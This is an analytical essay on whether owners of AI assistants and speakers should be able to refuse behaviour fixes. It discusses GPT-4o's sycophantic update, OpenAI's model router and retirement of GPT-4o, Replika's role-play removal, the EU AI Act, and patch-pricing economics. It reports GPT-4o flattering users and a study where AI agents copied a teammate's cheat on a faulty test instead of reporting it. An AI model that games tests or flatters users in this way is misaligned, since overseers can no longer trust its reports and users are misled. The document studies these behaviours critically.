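On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI had to undo the update later that month because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

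OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

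A hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one. Two new signals each score the flattering answer four points higher, but have 0.3 times the weight of the main signal. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points. With both, it scores 0.4 points lower, and training starts to favour flattery.

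The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to decide whether a model could launch, so it relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the GPT-4o update had caused the model to flatter users. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everybody to the earlier GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI restored the whole previous model rather than removing only the part of the training that caused the flattery, so users presumably also lost whatever the update had improved.

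ChatGPT's users couldn't refuse the update, or keep it once OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had put too little detail in its release notes. It promised to explain even small updates in future and to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to stop a launch. A manufacturer whose products rely on a hosted model would want the same information, preferably before its customers notice that the products behave differently.

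### Version pinning and what old models cost

A maker can protect its customers from surprises like that through version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a hosted model instead of whichever is newest. The supplier then leaves those weights unchanged until it retires the version. Pinning gives the maker time to test a new model and lets it choose when to switch. The speaker's owner can't make that choice unless the maker offers it.

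A pinned model also keeps its faults. If the dangerous doses come from the weights, they will continue until the maker adds a filter, prompt or module, or moves to a newer version of the model. Pinning covers only the weights, so the assistant can still change when the maker edits the prompt.

Storing old weights costs little, but keeping them ready for use is more expensive because the supplier has to hold them in the memory of specialised chips. Suppose one server costs $50,000 a year and can handle 10,000 speakers. If 100,000 speakers use the same model, they need ten servers, which cost $5 per speaker a year. If 500 speakers stay on an older model that needs its own server, each costs $100 a year. Echterhoff and colleagues cited model size as a reason to avoid methods that keep both the old and new versions in memory.

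These invented figures represent a bad case. A supplier can load an old model only when someone needs it, if customers can accept a delay, and older models are often smaller than their successors. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of its ageing GPT-3.5 Turbo three times within a year, which suggests that it was not a burden to run. Staff also have to spend time testing each version and fixing any problems. Whether a company should be free to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to is a separate dispute.

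Add-on modules make it easier to let owners choose whether to take a fix, because owners with and without it can share one copy of the large model. Arif and colleagues measured a running overhead of 2.5% for their patch and 24% for a comparable adapter. Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of chip time, compared with about 96 hours to retrain the model for safety.

They also found a rough equivalent of the backport, which was to patch Llama 2 with answers from Aya 23, a safer model of a different family. The share of prompts with a toxic response fell to 8.3%, lower than with answers from a safer Llama 2. A supplier could similarly use its newest model to generate the answers for patching several older ones.

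Owners who go back to an old model will probably lose something too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 worsened 6.7% of the grades, but moving back worsened 21.8%. That may be a fair exchange for somebody who uses the speaker mainly for company and likes its old manner, but it would be a poor one for somebody who relies on it for facts.

### What separation could mean for each kind of fix

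Where the EU's separation rule covers a behaviour fix, a workable reading of "technically feasible" would require makers to separate out changes they chose to add, but not side effects they couldn't avoid. A speaker maker that trains the safer medicine answers and the new manner in one run has chosen to combine them, because it could have trained the old model on the medicine examples alone. The result might still sound a little different, but only as a side effect.

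A maker can separate a fix to a filter or a system prompt from other changes, because both are small pieces of software or text that it can change without altering anything else. It can also keep an old prompt for owners who decline a new personality. A maker that rents its model can do this too, since it controls the instructions it sends.

A maker can also supply an add-on module alone, if it has enough access to the model to train one. Patches can interfere with each other, which is a reason to offer one tested safety module instead of a choice of ten, but not a reason to combine that module with a new voice. A maker shouldn't have to rely on direct edits to weights just because they are easy to deliver separately, since the evidence that they work is weaker.

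When a fix is made by further training, a regulator could ask for a fix-only model, trained from the version owners already have, with a training penalty for unrelated changes. The maker would publish the model's regression rate, meaning how often it does worse than the old version on a fixed set of ordinary questions. Given the experimental results, requiring a rate of zero would be unreasonable. A sensible limit might depend on the danger, allowing more side effects for a fix that prevents overdoses than for one that stops the assistant from being rude. The test would also have to include questions that resemble the original fault, since a repaired model can pass a general test and still fail on those.

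Separation mostly fails only when the maker replaces the model. If the fix exists only in a new generation of models, it can't be combined with the old model's manner, although a prompt may imitate that manner. The maker can still add a filter or module to the old model for a while. Most experiments with removable modules used models with fewer than ten billion weights, so it is uncertain how well they would work on the largest assistants. If a module works in testing, the speaker's owner could have safer medicine answers in the old manner for another year or two.

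## Which behaviour fixes owners should be able to refuse

If the maker of the hypothetical speaker can supply the safer medicine answers (change B) separately, it could also let the owner refuse them. The speaker would then keep giving dangerous dosage advice to the owner and anyone else in the house who asked. People have debated this kind of choice mostly for chatbots and companion apps, where makers have already forced large behaviour changes on paying customers.

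### The case for owner control

The owner paid for the speaker and may have chosen it for the way it answers. When OpenAI began overriding its subscribers' choice of model in 2025, one subscriber wrote that adults should choose according to their own "workflow, context, and risk tolerance" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). People also come to rely on particular answers, and the maker doesn't know which ones a household depends on.

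Owners also have reason to distrust the maker's labels, as HP's Dynamic Security and Microsoft's "security-only" update of July 2019 showed. If owners can refuse a change, they don't need to work out the maker's motive.

The argument from payment is strongest for software stored in the product. It is weaker for a model in a data centre, because the price of a speaker doesn't obviously include a promise to run the same model for ten years. Owning a product also doesn't normally give the owner the right to endanger other people with it.

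### The case for compulsory fixes

In *Designing User Incentives for Cybersecurity*, August, August and Shin (2014) based their argument on harm to others. They compared patching to emissions inspections for cars and to the immunisations most US states require before a child can attend school. They accepted that users would have valid complaints about restarts, lost control and badly designed patches, but thought that society's interest in security should prevail. Even so, they wanted to charge users for the right to refuse patches rather than abolish that right.

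An unfixed behaviour can also harm people inside the home. A child or visiting grandparent who asks the speaker about medicine never agreed to the owner's decision to refuse the fix and probably doesn't know about it. The American road safety regulator had a similar worry when it asked why Tesla let drivers switch off part of its fix for Autopilot.

Many owners can't judge the risk to themselves either. People ask about a dose because they don't know it, so they won't notice a wrong answer. One participant in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) told a dissatisfied ChatGPT user that the user might be able to steer the older model correctly, but "many people could not".

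That argument could justify overriding almost any preference an adult has. It also depends on the maker having better judgement than the owner, which was hardly the case with OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. If all behaviour changes were compulsory, owners would have to accept the bad ones too.

### Who could be hurt

On a middle view, whether owners should be able to refuse a behaviour fix depends on who would suffer if they did. This follows the principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. Mill did not extend this freedom to children.

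By this test, the owner may refuse the speaker's new voice and manner (change C), since refusing them puts nobody else at risk. The medicine fix is different because anyone in the kitchen can talk to the speaker. But the right to refuse could apply to each person instead of each device. A nurse who finds the new answers too cautious could turn the fix off in the app on her own phone, while the kitchen speaker kept it for everyone else.

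The test also divides fixes for attacks on the model. If a hidden instruction on a web page can make the assistant reveal its owner's playlists, the harm falls mostly on the owner. If the same trick can make the assistant send messages to everyone in the owner's address book, other people have an interest in the fix.

It gives the least guidance about behaviour that harms only the user, but does so gradually or when the user is in no state to decide. Several real disputes have been about such behaviour.

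### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. When a ChatGPT conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could switch a message from the user's chosen model to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

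Users couldn't turn the router off. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they couldn't keep a chat on GPT-4o, the model they were paying to use. They wrote that the substitute was more limited and filtered, and that this affected their projects. OpenAI later explained that some replies would carry a note saying that GPT-5 had written them, according to a passage quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. A note is better than expecting people to ask which model replied, but it doesn't give them a choice of model.

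OpenAI's case was strongest for the router's original purpose. The Decoder reported that the company first described this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and that Turley's statement extended it to emotional topics in general. Someone in acute distress may be at serious risk and may be unable to judge which model to use. A novelist writing a funeral scene is not in that position, and Turley's statement included no figures showing that routing such conversations prevented harm.

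OpenAI was already running both models, so it could have offered a way to turn off routing without maintaining any old software. A reasonable compromise would have been to let adults turn off routing for emotional topics while OpenAI kept it for signs of immediate danger. The router would still misjudge borderline cases, but its mistakes would affect fewer people.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and some suspected the company of deliberately misleading them. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to ITPro.

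OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. That share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. TechRadar reported that OpenAI also thought its newer GPT-5.2 had many of the features people liked in GPT-4o.

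OpenAI did not present the withdrawal of GPT-4o as a safety fix, although it could have. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described the model's style as people-pleasing and noted that some users had become attached to it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this influenced the decision. If safety was the main reason, OpenAI should have said so and explained the danger. Customers have an ordinary complaint about a discontinued service if the main reason was cost.

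An adult who prefers GPT-4o mostly risks harm to themselves, so the middle view gives OpenAI little ground for taking the model away. That doesn't oblige OpenAI to run the model indefinitely for $20 a month or any other price. A subscriber can cancel and lose at most the rest of the current billing period. Someone who bought a speaker for several years of use has a better claim to a long transition.

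Forcing a change on people who dislike it may not work either. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model in its API, which lets other programs use its models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Three days before the withdrawal, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own replacements. These may lack protections that ChatGPT puts around its models, so the people most attached to the old behaviour could end up with fewer safeguards than before.

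### Replika's removal of erotic role play

Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half of its users treated their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka, Replika's maker, tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning, so companions that had responded to flirting the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

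De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the update, about 23 posts a day were negative, a quarter of the total. Afterwards, 141 a day were negative, or 38%. The total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). They found no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023.

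*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the fivefold rise as causal evidence that changes to an app can damage mental health. De Freitas and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that a before-and-after comparison of these posts can't establish causation. People who were upset had more reason to post, and the mental health figure comes from a search for set phrases. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described the writer's own struggles or someone else's, and 32 linked them to changes in Replika. The posts are good evidence that some people were badly hurt, but they can't establish how many.

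The team then ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Some imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested, while others imagined no change. Asked to rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale, the first group averaged 51 and the second 8. The average after a cold update fell to 39 if the company let users return to the original companion, so the option to revert removed only about a quarter of the extra mourning. Offering that option when nothing had changed raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

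Even improvements can feel like a loss. In another experiment, participants whose imagined companion had become better at understanding language reported 21 points of mourning, compared with 14 when nothing had changed. Reactions to real updates may be weaker or stronger, but these results suggest that a user can lose something through a behaviour fix even when the maker has bundled nothing with it.

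Luka had reason to act, because children were at risk and the regulator was threatening a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. But age checks addressed the risk to children directly, whereas removing the feature worldwide also took it from adults who had paid for it. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February switch back. With that cut-off, Luka respected what existing customers had bought, while new customers could see what they were getting.

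It is harder to say whether the companions were good for the adults who wanted them back. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an earlier analysis of 582 Reddit posts, which found patterns of dependence resembling those in dysfunctional human relationships. Some users felt that Replika had needs they had to look after. A dependent user may not be choosing freely, but suddenly removing the companion is a poor treatment for dependence. A maker worried about this could reduce the behaviour in stages, explain why, and direct people to help before the change begins.

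### AI agents that copy one another

An unfixed assistant might also harm others by changing how other assistants behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete.

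When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

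These results are a reason not to assume that an owner's refusal affects only the owner's own assistant, but they don't apply directly to household products. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. More importantly, the agents could read one another's work, which two speakers that answer questions separately can't do.

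The result would matter more in a home where several assistants share a memory. Suppose a heating assistant records a safety check it never carried out, and the household log accepts the entry. Another assistant that reads the log might learn to skip its own checks. Vaid's experiments suggest this effect may not last. Among fresh agents given only the notes of an earlier agent that had seen a cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen none. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

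The choice of model also made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A household could therefore reduce the risk by using assistants that don't copy bad examples, or by stopping the unfixed assistant from writing to the shared memory. Either would protect the other assistants without forcing the unfixed assistant's owner to accept the fix.

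### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some fixes compulsory for companies that provide AI systems. Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

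Article 20 doesn't mention owners who refuse a correction. The duty falls on the provider, and an owner's refusal doesn't make a faulty system comply. The provider's options include disabling the system, so an owner who refuses could lose the use of it altogether.

The speaker would almost certainly fall outside this duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Wrong medicine doses could arguably do that. But the product must also need an outside assessment because of health or safety risks, and an ordinary speaker doesn't.

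Another rule in the same regulation comes much closer to the middle view and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse that it observes or that people report. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

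For intimate images, only the consent of the person shown matters. This is right, because the owner isn't the victim. A provider that let owners switch off its safeguards would have trouble arguing that those safeguards were adequate. Under the regulation's preamble, however, what is reasonable depends on how the provider releases the system, including as open source, where the provider may be unable to reach copies that people have already downloaded.

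### When a maker calls a change a safety fix

The safety label is easiest to misuse when one change both protects people and earns money. Suppose the maker changes the speaker's answers about medicine so that they recommend asking a pharmacist and name a pharmacy chain that pays for the mention. The maker could describe the whole change as a safety fix, even though only the advice to ask a pharmacist makes people safer and naming the chain is advertising.

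A change's effect on revenue doesn't show whether it is a genuine fix. Replika removed role play in response to a real concern about children, and this hurt the company's income. De Freitas and colleagues found that posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Other genuine fixes save money, for instance by avoiding lawsuits. Companies and users can also describe the same change very differently. OpenAI presented ChatGPT's router as extra care for sensitive conversations, while some subscribers accused the company of secretly giving them inferior models.

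It is more useful to ask whether the fix would work equally well without the part that makes money. The pharmacy advice would work equally well without the chain's name, so the name is a separate commercial change. So that outsiders can check this, the maker should have to name the fault, publish a test that reveals it, and give the results before and after the change. An outside tester can put the same 1,000 questions about doses to both versions without knowing the maker's motives.

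Some changes will remain hard to classify. An assistant that flatters people less may be safer for someone with delusions but less pleasant for nearly everyone else. A tester can measure the flattery, but whether it was a fault is partly a matter of opinion.

### Charging for the right to refuse

Lawmakers could also leave the label alone and put a price on refusal. The economists Terrence August, Duy Dao and Kihoon Kim worked out the consequences in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*. In their model, a company sells one version of its software to customers who keep control of patching, and a second version, usually cheaper, that patches itself. In simplified notation, a customer who values the software at v can choose among these results:

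- Keep control and install the patches: v − p − k
- Keep control and leave the software unpatched: v − p − r(u) × v
- Give up control: v − d − a − s × v

Here p is the price with control and d is the price without it. The cost of testing and installing patches oneself is k, and a is the inconvenience of automatic patches. The share of the software's value that a customer expects to lose to attacks is r(u), which grows with the number of unpatched users, u. The share they expect to lose to faulty automatic patches is s. Customers can also decide not to buy.

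Under broad conditions, charging for control reduced the number of unpatched users and raised the company's profit. Total welfare rose where automatic patching was costly enough that nobody would have chosen it without a discount. It fell slightly where automatic patching was cheap, because some people stopped buying the software and some careful customers switched to automatic patches that suited them less well.

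An example shows why a company might like this rule even when it does nothing for security. Suppose the software is worth between $0 and $100 to 1,000 potential customers, spread evenly. Patching it oneself costs $40, and automatic patching costs $10 plus 36% of the software's value. Attacks are so common that nobody would leave the software unpatched. The formulas then give a best single price of $27. If the company charges extra for control over patching, its best prices are $30 with control and $27 without. The same 422 people buy the software, but the number who patch it themselves falls from 167 to 83. Revenue rises by about 2%, all of it from customers who patch the software themselves and so posed no security risk to others.

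Charging owners who refuse can do more good when refusals really put others at risk. In the earlier example of 100 speaker owners, each unpatched speaker caused $10 of harm to other people. If owners had to pay $10 to refuse the bundle of a security fix and advertisements, the 30 who disliked the advertisements would install the bundle and the 20 who detested them would pay. The total gain would be $860, compared with $660 if everyone had to install the bundle and $1,500 if the maker supplied the fix alone.

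But the maker would set the fee to suit itself, not to match the harm. With a bundle like this one, it would also earn advertising money from owners who accepted and fees from those who refused, so worse advertisements could bring in more fees. The fee would therefore have to apply only to separate security fixes. August, Dao and Kim also found that their scheme fits hosted software poorly because the supplier does the patching, which rules it out for most fixes to an assistant in a data centre. For the medicine answers, a fee would let a household pay to keep putting its guests at risk.

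### Six rules applied to the invented speaker

The table compares this charge with five other rules. The rule on refusal without loss of function extends the EU's ecodesign law for televisions. The rule on exit with a refund adapts the right to leave that EU law gives subscribers to digital services.

| Rule | A: closes remote takeover | B: safer medicine answers | C: new voice and manner | D: sponsored answers | Cost | Main failure |
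|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for fixes | Arrives alone | Arrives alone where the maker can separate it | Arrives later | Arrives later | A second version to build and test | The maker can impose C and D the next day |
| Refusal without loss of function | Owner may refuse | Owner may refuse | Owner keeps the old voice | Owner avoids them | Keeping old versions and models running | Owners can refuse fixes that protect other people |
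| Exit with a refund | Owner installs it or returns the speaker | Same as for A | Owner gets money but loses the old voice | Owner gets money but no speaker without advertisements | Refunds and discarded speakers | Doesn't help anyone who wants to keep the product |
| Paid right to refuse | Most accept, some pay to stay exposed | Guests remain at risk in homes that pay | Becomes a fee for the old voice unless excluded | Becomes a fee to avoid advertisements unless excluded | Higher prices for careful customers | The maker profits from unpleasant updates |
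| Outside checks on labels | Tester confirms the label | Tester confirms it if dangerous doses become rarer | Can't pass as a safety fix | Can't pass as a safety fix | Testing fees and some delay | Gives owners no right to refuse anything |
| Compulsory fixes for grave external harm | Everybody gets it | Every shared speaker gets it | Not covered | Not covered | Owners must live with a fix's side effects | Somebody has to decide which harms are grave |

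A separate channel for security fixes should come first, since most of the other rules work badly without it. If a security fix arrives alone, the maker can install it on every connected speaker without forcing other changes on the owner. When a flaw could seriously harm other people, owners shouldn't be able to keep the speaker online without the fix, even though the Cyber Resilience Act will let them.

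B should be compulsory on any speaker that other people can use. An adult could still turn it off for their own account, after a plain warning about the doses. Because compulsory fixes can go wrong, the maker should have to publish what else changed and withdraw any fix that does more harm than the fault it was meant to repair. Outside checks needn't delay an urgent release, because the maker could send the fix out at once under its own label and a tester could examine it in the following weeks. If the tester found sponsored answers in the release, the maker would have to remove them and leave the fix in place.

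Owners should be able to refuse C and D and still receive A and B. They should be able to refuse D for as long as the maker supports the speaker, because this requires little more than an off switch. The cost to the maker is almost entirely lost advertising income, which it could have included in the speaker's price. Refusing C, and so keeping the old voice and manner, may require the maker to run an old model for a shrinking number of people. A fixed period, announced before the sale, would be fairer for C than a permanent right.

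An adult who lives alone and wants to keep a flattering assistant could then do so until that period ended. The maker could explain the risk and keep a narrow safeguard for immediate danger, but it shouldn't replace the assistant's whole manner for the owner's own good. When the period ended, the owner should get several months' notice and, if the maker had advertised the assistant's manner, some money back.
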